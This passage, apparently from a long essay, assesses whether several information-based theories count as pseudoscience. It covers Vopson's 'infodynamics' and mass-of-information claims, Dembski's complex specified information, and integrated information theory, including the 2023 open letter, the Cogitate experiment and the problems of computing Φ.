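In 2022 he proposed a different test. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, they annihilate each other and normally produce two gamma rays. Vopson assumes that each particle also stores information, which the collision erases. According to AIP's summary of his proposal, the erasure should produce two additional infrared photons with wavelengths of around 50 micrometres. A photon of that wavelength has an energy of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 1.4 times kT ln 2 at room temperature. The experiment would be difficult because everything at room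 temperature also glows faintly at this wavelength. Vopson hoped that someone would do it soon, but no result seems to have appeared.

The mass claim passes Popper's test because a sensitive enough detector could contradict its prediction by finding no extra photons. It is a scientific conjecture supported by a bad argument. In 2020 Vopson said plainly that nobody had verified it, as a scientist should. Two years later, Vopson and Lepadatu still said it awaited confirmation, but also called it "necessary in order to fulfill the thermodynamic laws of physics". It is not necessary, because Landauer's principle already balances the energy.

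### A second law for information

Vopson and Lepadatu also announced a "second law of infodynamics". The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Under their law, the entropy of stored information never rises. They define this entropy as

S = N × H × k ln 2,

where N is the number of stored symbols and H is the Shannon entropy per symbol.

Vopson and Lepadatu's first evidence is a computer simulation of a magnetic film. They wrote the word "INFORMATION" on it as 88 binary digits, 49 0s and 39 1s, which gives H = 0.991 bits per digit and a total of about 87 bits. Heat then randomly flipped the film's magnetic grains until, after about 50 simulated minutes, no digits were left. They therefore set N, the number of digits, to zero, which made the entropy zero too.

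This result depends on removing unreadable digits from the count. Someone who kept reading all 88 places would find random 0s and 1s, whose entropy is 88 bits, slightly more than at the start. The mutual information between the written digits and the film's later state does fall to zero. But the data-processing inequality already implies that this can't rise as the film decays, so the simulation gives no reason to add a new law.

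### The evidence from SARS-CoV-2

The second piece of evidence comes from the virus that causes COVID-19. Its genome is a string of 29,903 nucleotides, each with one of four bases, A, C, G or U. Vopson and Lepadatu calculated the entropy from how often each base occurs. For the first genome sequenced in Wuhan, the calculation is:

| Base | Share of genome | Surprisal | Share × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
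| A | 29.9% | 1.74 bits | 0.521 bits |
| C | 18.4% | 2.44 bits | 0.449 bits |
| G | 19.6% | 2.35 bits | 0.461 bits |
| U | 32.1% | 1.64 bits | 0.526 bits |

The total is 1.957 bits per nucleotide, a little below the 2 bits that equally common bases would give. The order of the bases doesn't affect this entropy, so shuffling or sorting them would leave it unchanged, but the string would no longer make a virus. The entropy therefore doesn't measure the genetic information that a cell uses to build the virus's proteins.

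Vopson and Lepadatu selected ten genomes collected over 22 months, with 0 to 49 mutations. The entropy fell from 1.9570243 to 1.9562614 bits per nucleotide, a loss of about 23 of the whole genome's 58,500 bits. They suggested that an "entropic force", rather than chance, might govern mutations, and that scientists might one day predict them.

In *Shannon information and COVID-19*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum, Andy Walsh reproduced their figures exactly. He then looked at a larger sample, which had the same overall trend. He put the change at 0.03% (the published figures give nearly 0.04%) and called it consistent with a random walk, in which entropy drifts up and down by chance. He also calculated that 12 extra nucleotides would restore the lost bits, well within the normal variation in the genome's length.

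Another participant, Dan Eastwood, had simulated a random walk with 40 letters, ten of each kind. Over about 400 random mutations, the entropy often drifted down for a while and then jumped up. But this is a poor model of the virus because it starts at the maximum of 2 bits per letter, from which entropy can only fall. The real genome starts below the maximum, so if every possible change were equally likely, 49 mutations would raise its total entropy by about 6 bits on average, give or take 4. A fall of 23 bits would then be very surprising.

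Walsh's other suggestion explains the fall better. The genome was gaining A and U, perhaps because some mutations are more common than others in human cells. Each C that changes to U lowers the total by about 0.8 bits, so 28 more changes in that direction than in the reverse would account for the entire fall. Such a bias is ordinary biology, and the fall would stop once changes in the two directions balanced.

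The trend has some independent support. Ostrowski, Ozimek and Fornalski, in *Entropy of Mutating Viruses*, found that entropy declined steadily in SARS-CoV-2, HIV and influenza, and took this to confirm Vopson's hypothesis. Their finding makes the decline more likely to be real, but biased mutation could cause it in all three viruses.

A law must also account for the cases that don't seem to fit it. A single mutation from U to C raises a genome's entropy by 0.8 bits, and writing a new file to a disk raises the disk's entropy by far more. Vopson and Lepadatu's table also contains two tiny rises, from a Japanese sample to a Spanish one and from the Spanish sample to a South Korean one. These cases refute the law if it forbids every rise. If it allows exceptions, Vopson and Lepadatu need to specify them, but they leave the question of fluctuations to future studies while calling the law "universally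 applicable".

### From viruses to gravity

Vopson later extended the law to atoms, mathematical symmetries and cosmology in *The second law of infodynamics and its implications for the simulated universe* (2023), and presented the results as apparent evidence that the universe is a computer simulation. In *Is gravity evidence of a computational universe?* (2025), he combined the law with the mass claim to argue that gravity pulls objects together in order to reduce their information entropy. He explains, as reported in the University of Portsmouth's *Is our universe the ultimate computer*, that a computer needs less effort to track one object than many.

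The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video that the gravity paper had mathematical errors, misinterpreted information and "makes no sense at all". Vopson (2025) replied in *Response to Sabine Hossenfelder's Commentary on Vopson's Paper* that she had given no explicit mathematical rebuttal or counterexample. He included a transcript of the video so that readers could judge.

The paper's two premises are the mass claim, which nobody has confirmed, and the second law of infodynamics, which fails for something as simple as saving a file. Even a flawless derivation from them would give little reason to believe the conclusion. Arriving at Newton's law of gravity doesn't help, since everyone knew the answer in advance. The meaning of information entropy has also changed, from readable digits on a film to the frequencies of letters in a genome, and then to the effort of tracking objects in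 space. A trend in one of these quantities is not evidence about the others.

The programme does badly by Lakatos's standard because it has mostly reinterpreted known facts, and its one surprising prediction remains untested. Hansson's definition gives a less clear answer. Vopson has promoted the same doctrine for years and calls his law a discovery, as the persistent biochemist might. But he also published data that others can check with about five lines of code, proposed an experiment that could prove him wrong, and answered a critic in print. "Bad science" describes this work better than "pseudoscience", though that could change if he kept defending the mass claim after a good experiment had failed to find the photons.

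### Dembski's complex specified information

William Dembski, a mathematician and theologian, has used information theory to support intelligent design, the view that living things are the work of an intelligent designer. He calls an event complex if it is improbable, and measures its information as −log₂ p bits, where p is the event's probability. This measure is Shannon's surprisal. The event is specified if it also matches a pattern that someone could have described independently of it. For example, an arrow hitting a target is a specified event if the target was painted beforehand, but not if it was painted around the arrow afterwards.

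Dembski estimated that no specified event with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ would happen by chance in the history of the universe. Since log₂ 10¹⁵⁰ is about 498, this gives a threshold of roughly 500 bits, the surprisal of 500 heads in a row. He also proposed a "Law of Conservation of Information", under which neither chance nor natural law, alone or together, can produce complex specified information, so if living things have it, they must have a designer.

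The most detailed rebuttal is *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's “complex specified information”* by Elsberry and Shallit (2009), which shows that the number of bits depends on which probability Dembski uses. One of his examples is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which starts with random letters and repeatedly mutates and selects them until they read "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". There are about 10⁴⁰ strings of that length, so the phrase has 133 bits if all of them are equally likely. But the program always reaches the phrase, so given the program, its probability is 1 and it has 0 bits. Dembski uses the 0-bit figure to argue that evolutionary programs cannot generate complexity, and the 133-bit figure when he treats the phrase as an instance of specified complexity.

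If all strings of a given length count as equally likely, the conservation law is false. Elsberry and Shallit give a simple counterexample:

1. Begin with an empty string.
2. Toss a coin, and add a 0 to both ends for heads or a 1 to both ends for tails.
3. Repeat.

Each coin toss adds the same digit to both ends of a string, 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Heads, tails, tails gives 00, then 1001, then 110011. The result is always a palindrome, a pattern anyone could specify in advance. After n tosses the string has 2n digits, and only one in 2ⁿ strings of that length is a palindrome. After 500 tosses, a coin and a fixed rule have therefore produced 500 bits of complex specified information.

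Dembski could reply that the rule makes a palindrome certain, so the string really has 0 bits. But then he would have to treat living things the same way and calculate how probable they are given evolution. For his main biological example, the flagellum, a whip-like tail that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to swim, he instead calculates the chance that its proteins would come together at random, which no reputable biologist thinks is how it arose. The result also depends heavily on guesses, such as that ten different proteins could stand in for each protein in the flagellum. Raising that number to 22 would lift the chance of getting the right proteins in one place above 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

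The conservation law sounds like Shannon's data-processing inequality, but the two are about different quantities. In another of Elsberry and Shallit's examples, a rule turns any ten-digit binary string into more than a thousand 1s followed by a 0. There are only 1,024 possible inputs, so the output has at most 10 bits of entropy, as Shannon's theory requires. But it has more than a thousand bits of Dembski's information if all strings of its length count as equally likely.

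Dembski also uses his terms inconsistently. He says 16-digit credit card numbers contain complex specified information, although a random one has only 53 bits. He cites the physicist Paul Davies's use of "specified complexity" as if it supported his own, but Davies meant high Kolmogorov complexity, while Dembski applies the term to strings that are easy to compress. He is equivocating between two technical senses of "complexity", not between bits and meaning.

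The mathematical law is falsifiable, and the palindromes show that it is false. The method for detecting design is harder to refute because of how Dembski treats possible counterexamples. When someone raised the natural nuclear reactors at Oklo in Gabon, he replied that if they met his criterion, it would only indicate that such things "actually do involve design". Elsberry and Shallit conclude that his claims are, for him, unfalsifiable. Dembski's reply is an example of one of Hansson's warning signs, arranging a test so that it can only confirm a theory.

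Dembski's work also meets both of Hansson's conditions. It conflicts with what biologists know about evolution, and he presents it as having a "rigorous information-theoretic underpinning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls intelligent design a reduced version of creationism, which scholars almost unanimously regard as pseudoscience.

Looking for signs of intelligence is not pseudoscientific. In 1967, when Jocelyn Bell discovered radio pulses from space arriving regularly every 1.337 seconds, her team considered an intelligent source and named the signal LGM-1, for "little green men". Dembski's method would have had them infer design after ruling out every known natural cause. That would have been a mistake, because the pulses came from a spinning neutron star, a kind of object they had not yet identified. Bell's team instead weighed design against the alternatives. They soon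 found similar signals from other parts of the sky, and a natural cause seemed much more likely than several separate civilisations sending the same kind of pulse.

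## Integrated information theory and the pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called integrated information theory (IIT) pseudoscience. IIT is much better established in its field than Vopson's or Dembski's ideas are in theirs. Leading journals publish papers on it, and doctors have used a measure it inspired to assess patients with brain injuries. IIT also resembles the argument that critics of "information" attack, because it equates the amount of consciousness in a system with a quantity that its early versions measured in bits.

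The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. In the late 1990s, he and Gerald Edelman had proposed that brain activity supports consciousness when it is both integrated and differentiated, because each experience is a single whole and one of a vast number of possible experiences. IIT extended this proposal from brains to all physical systems.

### From experience to Φ

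Most theories of consciousness start with the brain and ask which of its processes produce experience. Tononi starts with properties that he thinks every experience has, and asks what a physical system must be like to have matching properties. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list six of these "axioms" in the current version, IIT 4.0. Each has a corresponding requirement, which Tononi calls a postulate:

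| Axiom | What it says of experience | What it requires of the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | It has causes and effects |
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for whoever has it | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | It is one whole, not several experiences | Its causes and effects do not reduce to those of its parts |
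| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, no more and no less | It has a definite border and level of detail |
| Composition | It has parts that stand in relations, such as a blue book on a piano | Its subsets have causes and effects that overlap |

The right-hand column follows from the middle one only if we accept IIT's bridge principle. This principle assumes that every essential property of experience has a counterpart in the causes and effects of whatever underlies the experience.

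The full calculation is long, but an early version shows the idea. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, set it out in 2014. According to Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Hold B in its present state, set A at random and let the system take one step. The entropy of B's next state is the number of bits by which A affects B.
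3. Do the same with A and B swapped, and add the two numbers.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two, and find the division across which the parts affect each other least, allowing for their size. The sum for that division is Φ.

Two units, A and B, can each be on or off. If each unit copies the other at every step, setting A at random makes B's next state equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit. The same holds in the other direction, so Φ is 2 bits. If each unit copies only itself, setting A at random makes no difference to B, and Φ is zero.

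| | Units copy each other | Units copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| What the pair's present state tells about its next state | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What each unit alone tells about its own next state | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Φ | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The mutual information between a pair's present and next states is two bits whether the units copy each other or each copies itself. Separating the units destroys both bits in the first case but neither in the second, and Φ measures this loss.

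Φ also depends on finding the system's weakest division. Suppose two pairs of mutually copying units don't affect each other. The four units together have 4 bits of information about their next state, but separating the pairs wouldn't lose any of this information, so Φ for the four is zero. IIT would treat them as two systems with 2 bits each. The search quickly becomes enormous, since even 100 units can be divided in two in more than 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

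In IIT 4.0, the calculation also covers what a system's present state implies about its past, and the system can be divided into any number of parts. The theory now uses separate quantities for two purposes that the early Φ served together. System integrated information, φₛ, determines which systems are conscious. A system qualifies only if its φₛ is higher than that of every system it overlaps with. Each conscious system has a "cause-effect structure", made up of the causes and effects of its subsets and the overlaps between them. The shape of this structure is supposed to determine what the experience is like. Φ, now a sum over the whole structure, is supposed to determine how much experience there is. By the same rule that picks out conscious systems, whether to describe a brain in neurons or molecules, and in milliseconds or seconds, depends on which choice gives the highest values.

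### "1 bit of consciousness"

In 2008 Tononi wrote that a photodiode, a light sensor with two states, "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". John Searle quoted this in a 2013 exchange in The New York Review of Books with Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, whose book on consciousness Searle had reviewed. At first sight, Tononi commits the fallacy that critics describe, inferring that the device has a bit of experience because it carries a bit of information.

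Searle objected that a photodiode contains information only for a conscious observer who knows what it does. Koch and Tononi replied that they agreed with him about Shannon's information and had therefore introduced a different kind, integrated information, which consists of "differences that make a difference" to the system itself. Searle answered that the integrated information in a smartphone or a proton depended just as much on an observer.

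He was wrong about this. An experimenter can test whether setting one unit changes what another does next, and the result does not depend on what anyone takes the units to represent. The experimenter has to choose which units to examine, but, as Ma and Kanai argued about voltages, choosing what to measure doesn't create the result.

Searle had a better objection, which he called the deepest. Even if Koch and Tononi could define integrated information without reference to observers, he asked, why should a system that has it feel anything? Starting from experience does not answer this. If the axioms are true and the bridge principle holds, every conscious system must satisfy the postulates. It doesn't follow that every system that satisfies them is conscious, just as "all swans have feathers" does not make a sparrow a swan. IIT also needs this converse claim, and the conclusion that a photodiode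 is conscious follows from it rather than from anything people notice about their own experience.

They also argued about where consciousness would stop. Searle wrote that it cannot spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam", because there has to be a point where one person's ends and another's begins. Koch and Tononi replied that IIT provides such a point, since only local peaks of integrated information are conscious. Each American is therefore conscious, but the United States is not. This answers the question of borders but still leaves consciousness nearly everywhere, as Koch's book had said openly ("the entire cosmos is suffused with sentience"). Barrett and colleagues describe the result as a tiling of space and time without gaps, in which nearly all the tiles have only a trace of experience. They suggest calling such traces "proto-consciousness" and don't regard them as a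 problem, because they think every account of how matter relates to experience looks implausible on close inspection.

Romain Brette, the critic of neural codes, made a related complaint in his blog post *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*. He argues that defining information as a reduction of uncertainty is circular, because uncertainty presupposes someone who knows something, and IIT never specifies what the subject knows. But the probabilities in IIT describe what would happen if an experimenter put the system in each of its possible states. They don't depend on what anyone knows, though they do make experience depend on states the system is not in.

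Brette's examples show how strange that is. According to IIT, silent neurons can contribute to an experience as long as they could have fired. If the colour area of someone's cortex is silent because they are looking at a grey picture, they are conscious of the lack of colour, but if it is silent because a surgeon has removed it, they are not. Brette also asks about a brain area that someone has cooled until it stops working. Presumably it still counts if the cooling is reversible, but not if an implanted refrigerator keeps it cold permanently, unless the refrigerator might break down. This is the same puzzle as Maudlin's idle wire, and IIT's answer is that what never happens can change what someone feels, which most people find hard to believe.

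### Messages and feelings

In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Alireza Zaeemzadeh and Tononi explain that Shannon's information is correlational, while integrated information is causal. If one switch controls two lamps, the lamps share one bit of Shannon information, because each is on exactly when the other is. But forcing one lamp on does nothing to the other, so the two lamps by themselves have no integrated information. To find integrated information, a researcher has to intervene in a system as well as observe it.

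They also call Shannon's information extrinsic, since an engineer can calculate it between any source and any target. They call integrated information intrinsic, meaning that it concerns a system's power over itself. Entropy and mutual information are averages over all possible states, whereas integrated information is calculated for the system's current state. Adding another channel never lowers the mutual information, but adding a unit that nothing else depends on reduces φₛ to zero, as with the two pairs of copying units.

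The boldest contrast between IIT and Shannon's theory is about meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi imagine that Alice sees her house on fire and texts Bob. An engineer can use Shannon's theory to calculate how many binary digits the text needs. IIT is supposed to describe what Alice's experience of the fire means, which they equate with how it feels ("the feeling is the meaning"). On their account, the meaning is the cause-effect structure of Alice's brain at that moment, and she communicates it only if Bob's brain takes on a similar structure.

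Lombardi and López (2018) point out in *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* that in IIT, the meaning of a mechanism is its causal role within its own system. As most people use the term, the meaning of a word depends at least partly on what it refers to, which is usually somewhere else. If Alice were hallucinating and her brain were in exactly the same state, her experience would have the same meaning in IIT's sense, but her text would be false. A friend blind from birth would understand the text and call the fire brigade, even though his experience of fire is very different from hers. IIT is easier to defend as a theory of what experiences are like than as a theory of what messages mean.

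The charge of equivocation therefore mostly fails for the word "information". If we replace it with "irreducible causes and effects", the central claim of IIT becomes that an experience is identical to a structure of irreducible causes and effects. That claim is surprising and needs evidence, but no step towards it depends on the everyday sense of "information". Tononi does invite confusion by keeping the word, and a phrase like "1 bit of consciousness" sounds as if it has the authority of Shannon's unit. Some readers have also misread IIT as supporting the view that anything that processes information is conscious. Tononi and Koch hold that an ordinary computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, although a machine with the brain's physical pattern of connections would be.

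The word "intrinsic" is more troublesome because it has two meanings. In the axiom it means that an experience exists *for* someone, while in the postulate it means that a system acts on itself. A heater and a thermostat act on each other, so together they act on themselves, but this gives no reason to think that the temperature of the room is anything for them. In their letter to Searle, Koch and Tononi write of differences that matter "from its intrinsic perspective". If a perspective is just a set of effects on oneself, the photodiode may have one, but it doesn't follow that it has experiences. If a perspective is a point of view, the phrase assumes that the system has experiences. Someone who accepts IIT because the physical system has a "perspective" is equivocating. The formal theory avoids this because the axiom and the postulate are listed separately, and the claim that one must mirror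 the other is an explicit premise that readers can reject.

### Mistaken identity

Many critics reject IIT. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, call it a case of mistaken identity. They argue that Φ measures how efficiently a network with varied parts transfers information across the whole network, which is a real property but different from consciousness. They do not accuse IIT of using a word in two senses. Power grids, gene networks, some circuit boards and social networks all transfer information in this way, so IIT implies that they are conscious. Merker and his colleagues think IIT's supporters should have taken this as a refutation.

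Tononi would reject the word "transfer", because Shannon's theory is about sending messages from one place to another, while Φ concerns what a system specifies about its own past and future. He is right that these are different quantities, but the objection applies equally to his description. A power grid has irreducible effects on itself, and it is still unclear why that should amount to experience.

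Aaronson made the same objection with a calculation. He thinks no scientific theory could explain why there is experience at all, so he asks only that IIT distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones and agree with common sense in the clear cases. His counterexample is a system that stores a list of numbers. At each step, it treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at as many points as there are numbers. DVD players use such calculations to correct errors caused by scratches, because they make every group of outputs depend as much as possible on every group of inputs. This dependence also gives the system a huge Φ. After a small change to the definition of Φ so that it gives a single answer, Φ comes to half of all the information in the system. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain.

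Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* quotes Tononi's reply at length. Tononi didn't dispute the conclusion, and went further by saying that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates is conscious. Aaronson calculated that a square of a million gates has a Φ of around 1,000, because any cut down the middle goes through about 1,000 connections. If the gates are in a line instead, cutting one connection separates the two halves, so Φ stays tiny however long the line is.

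Tononi defended the conscious grid by asking Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Even this seemingly empty experience, he argued, contains a great many places, each left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Something physical must account for these relations, and he thought a grid has the right ones. His group later worked out the details. A connected patch of units in a grid cannot be divided without cutting a link, while two patches that do not touch can be separated without cutting any. The patches therefore overlap in the same way as the spots that a person can pick out in their visual field. Barrett and colleagues count this among IIT's main achievements, and note that no rival theory explains why visual experience is spread out in space.

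The match is interesting, but it has the same weakness as Schroeder's theory of meaning. Many things have the structure of a grid, including a chessboard and a street plan. Tononi can exclude most of them because their parts do not affect one another. But the match cannot show that a system with the right structure has any experience at all. As Aaronson put it, seeing a wall feels like something, but this doesn't mean that being a wall does. He also asked why a rope should be less conscious than a wall, since its points have an order too. IIT's supporters have since proposed an experience for rope-like structures, linking chains of neurons that connect in one direction to the feeling that time passes.

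Tononi's other defence was that science often overturns common sense, and that a theory should be judged by facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex only about 16 billion, yet people who lose the cerebellum remain conscious. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's structure, which consists of modules with few connections between them. Aaronson replied that Tononi was using common sense when it suited him. If we can't assume that a grid of gates is unconscious, he argued, we can't assume it of the cerebellum either. He compared IIT to a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. We would reject the thermometer's reading, because boiling water is one of the examples that define what we mean by "hot".

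Both sides have a point about the cerebellum. Patients without one can talk and report that they are still conscious, which shows that the cerebellum contributes little to the patients' experience. IIT's claim is stronger, because it is that the cerebellum has almost no experience of its own, and no patient can report on that.

Barrett and colleagues offer a newer defence of the grid, arguing that a high Φ should not be read as a lot of consciousness. Φ describes a single moment, and a grid whose gates are all off stays that way, so its experience would never change. The experience would also be of empty space, with no objects, thoughts or sense of time. They propose describing consciousness by several numbers, such as the average Φ, how much the structure changes and how complicated it is. An inactive grid would score high only on the first.

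This makes the conclusion less absurd, but Barrett and colleagues admit that on their reading it is no longer clear which aspect of experience Φ captures. In Tononi's theory, Φ *is* the quantity of consciousness. Their point about change also applies only to grids that are switched off, since a working error-correcting circuit changes its state all the time.

### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers cannot ask a grid whether it is conscious, but they can test what IIT implies about people. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature*, compared IIT with a leading rival, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). According to GNWT, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to the rest of the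 brain in a sudden burst called ignition. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions before the data came in.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture was easy to see and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some participants were in a brain scanner, others sat under sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and a smaller group were patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The design depended on varying the duration. A person who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds sees it for that whole time, so whatever underlies the experience should last as long.

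| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of the experience? | At the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas distinguished kinds of picture, but the prefrontal cortex carried little about some features, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | Ignition when the picture appears and again when it goes | Activity at the back followed the duration; there was generally no ignition when the picture went |
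| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | Frontal and early visual areas synchronised, but there was no lasting synchrony at the back |

The missing synchrony is a serious problem for IIT, because the theory attributes the unity of an experience to connections among the areas that support it. The missing ignition is an equally serious problem for GNWT. If the workspace has to update when a picture disappears, there should have been a burst of activity.

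IIT's supporters replied that the test of synchrony was too blunt because it included electrodes whose activity rose at any time after the picture appeared, not just those whose activity stayed high. It therefore covered many sites where IIT does not predict synchrony. They may be right, but an explanation of this sort can be offered after any failed prediction. The way to find out is to set the stricter rule for choosing electrodes in advance and run the experiment again.

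### What a pass would have proved

None of these predictions involved calculating Φ. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) examines the consequences. The Cogitate researchers had distinguished the mathematical core of each theory from its proposals about where in the brain consciousness arises, and expected that supporters might give up a proposal and keep the core. Chis-Ciure warns of a ratchet in which people say the theory has passed a test if a prediction succeeds, but blame an electrode or a frequency band if it fails.

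His remedy is to count a success in favour of a claim only if a failure would have counted against it. Probability theory supports him. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.9 if IIT's core is true and 0.6 if it is false. Getting the result then favours the core by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Not getting it has a probability of 0.1 if the core is true and 0.4 if it is false, so a failure counts against the core by 4 to 1. Anyone who insists that a failure does not count against the core must hold that the result was equally probable whether or not the core is true, and then a success would have been no evidence either.

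By this standard, the missing synchrony counts against a claim about human brains, but it does not refute the claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information. Finding the synchrony would not have supported that identity either.

### The letter and the replies

The open letter appeared after the consortium had presented its first results in public and the press had covered them, but before the *Nature* paper. The signatories objected that the experiment had not tested what is distinctive about IIT. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they wrote that the label "pseudoscience" should apply until the whole theory, not just "some hand-picked auxiliary components", is testable. They mentioned its panpsychist commitments and said that some readings of it make even plants conscious. They added that they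 did not think IIT lacked all intellectual merit.

Chis-Ciure's analysis supports the complaint about the experiment, but the argument from there to the charge of pseudoscience is much weaker. Hardly any theory can be tested as a whole, because a prediction always needs extra assumptions about instruments and conditions. The test that Chis-Ciure examined didn't test GNWT's core either, yet the letter did not call GNWT pseudoscience. The signatories would reply that GNWT doesn't imply that plants are conscious, but an implausible implication is a reason to think a theory false, not pseudoscientific.

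Erik Hoel, whose measure of effective information came up in the dispute about logic gates, defended IIT in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He did his doctorate with Tononi but had just published a book with several chapters on the theory's failures and limits. He objected to a large panel of experts deciding by declaration whether a theory is pseudoscience.

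The critics made their case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng et al., 2025) argues that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Its many co-authors include Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The best reason for thinking so comes from something IIT's supporters affirm. As Lombardi and López note, the theory implies that two systems can behave identically although only one of them is conscious. Suppose a network with feedback takes ten steps to answer a question. An engineer can build a longer network without feedback, using ten successive layers in place of the ten steps, that gives the same answer to every question. According to IIT, the network with feedback may be conscious, and the one without it cannot be. But both will give the same answer when asked whether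 they are conscious. Scientists learn about experience from what people say and do, so it seems that no experiment could show that IIT is right about the pair.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it applies to much more than IIT. A functionalist says that both networks are conscious or that neither is, and no experiment could confirm that claim either. The same is true of Searle's view that consciousness depends on the brain's causal powers and Bishop and Nasuto's view that it depends on metabolism. If having an untestable consequence made a theory pseudoscientific, only theories with no implications for such cases would survive. Scientists sometimes accept untestable consequences of a theory that has passed demanding tests elsewhere, as physicists do about the inside of black holes, but IIT's core has not yet passed such a test.

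Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*. They described the attack as a sign of crisis in the dominant computational-functionalist paradigm, which IIT challenges by starting from consciousness. They also wrote that the 2023 letter had "much fervor and little fact" (quoted by Zimmer, 2025, in the *New York Times*). Their diagnosis fits the argument about the two networks, which appeals most to people who already think that function is what matters. But it doesn't fit critics such as Searle, who spent decades attacking functionalism and wrote in 2013 that IIT did not seem to be a serious scientific proposal. The reply also cites decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work, which shows that IIT's supporters are serious but not that anyone can test the theory's core.

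Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth took a middle position. They examined the charge critically and tried to draw lessons for the whole field from the quarrel.

IIT is not pseudoscience by Hansson's criteria. Its supporters agreed in advance to tests that could count against the theory, and the unfavorable results appeared in *Nature*. The theory does not contradict well-established knowledge about the brain the way intelligent design contradicts biology. Its claim about photodiodes and grids is better described as metaphysics, and presenting that claim as confirmed by brain experiments is misleading.

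### Φ without a value

Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to IIT, identify a more basic obstacle to testing it. Nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, and nobody currently can, because the formula doesn't give a definite value for such a system.

IIT has trouble with memory, where a system's next state depends on earlier states as well as its present one. If a lamp repeats the sequence on, on, off, off and is on now, whether it will be on at the next step depends on whether it was on at the last one. IIT's formula uses the probability of each next state given only the present state, and for this lamp that probability has no single value without an assumption about the past. Treating all pasts as equally likely would give one half here, but Barrett and colleagues explain that this repair does not work for every system. Since IIT requires a comparison of every possible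 level of detail, a single level with this kind of memory leaves the result undefined. Brains have such memory at the levels that scientists normally use.

The formula also assumes that all states are initially equally likely, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity with no exact upper or lower limit, such as a neuron's voltage. Researchers have calculated Φ for toy systems made of a few indivisible on-off units. Neurons, however, can be divided down to particles, which physicists describe as disturbances in continuous fields. Barrett and colleagues think that IIT might need rewriting in terms of such fields, but do not know whether this is possible.

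When scientists report an approximation to Φ in a human brain, they are actually reporting a proxy, much as economists use a country's total output as a rough guide to its standard of living. An approximation has to come within a known distance of a definite value, as Newton's theory does when engineers use it instead of Einstein's to plot a rocket's course. Different proxies for Φ often move in opposite directions when researchers change the same model.

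The most successful of them is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers hold a magnetic coil against a person's head, stimulate the cortex with a brief pulse and record the electrical response across the scalp. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays near the coil and looks much the same at every electrode. When the person is awake, it spreads widely and differs from place to place. PCI measures this difference by how far a computer can compress the recording. A response that stays local or repeats itself compresses well and scores low. Random noise would also be hard to compress, as Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures imply. The researchers therefore average over many pulses, which removes activity that the pulse did not cause.

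PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake. Doctors have also used it to help judge whether brain-injured patients who cannot speak or move are conscious. This is a considerable achievement. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have devised PCI without some version of IIT.

The results with PCI do not confirm that consciousness is integrated information. PCI reflects at most two of IIT's six axioms, information and integration, and GNWT also gives reason to expect that a conscious brain will respond widely and in varied ways. Barrett and colleagues therefore separate "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities in every physical system, from "weak" IIT, which looks for measures that correlate with consciousness in particular experiments. The PCI results support weak IIT, which does not require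 photodiodes to be conscious and whose measure doctors can check against what patients say when they wake up.
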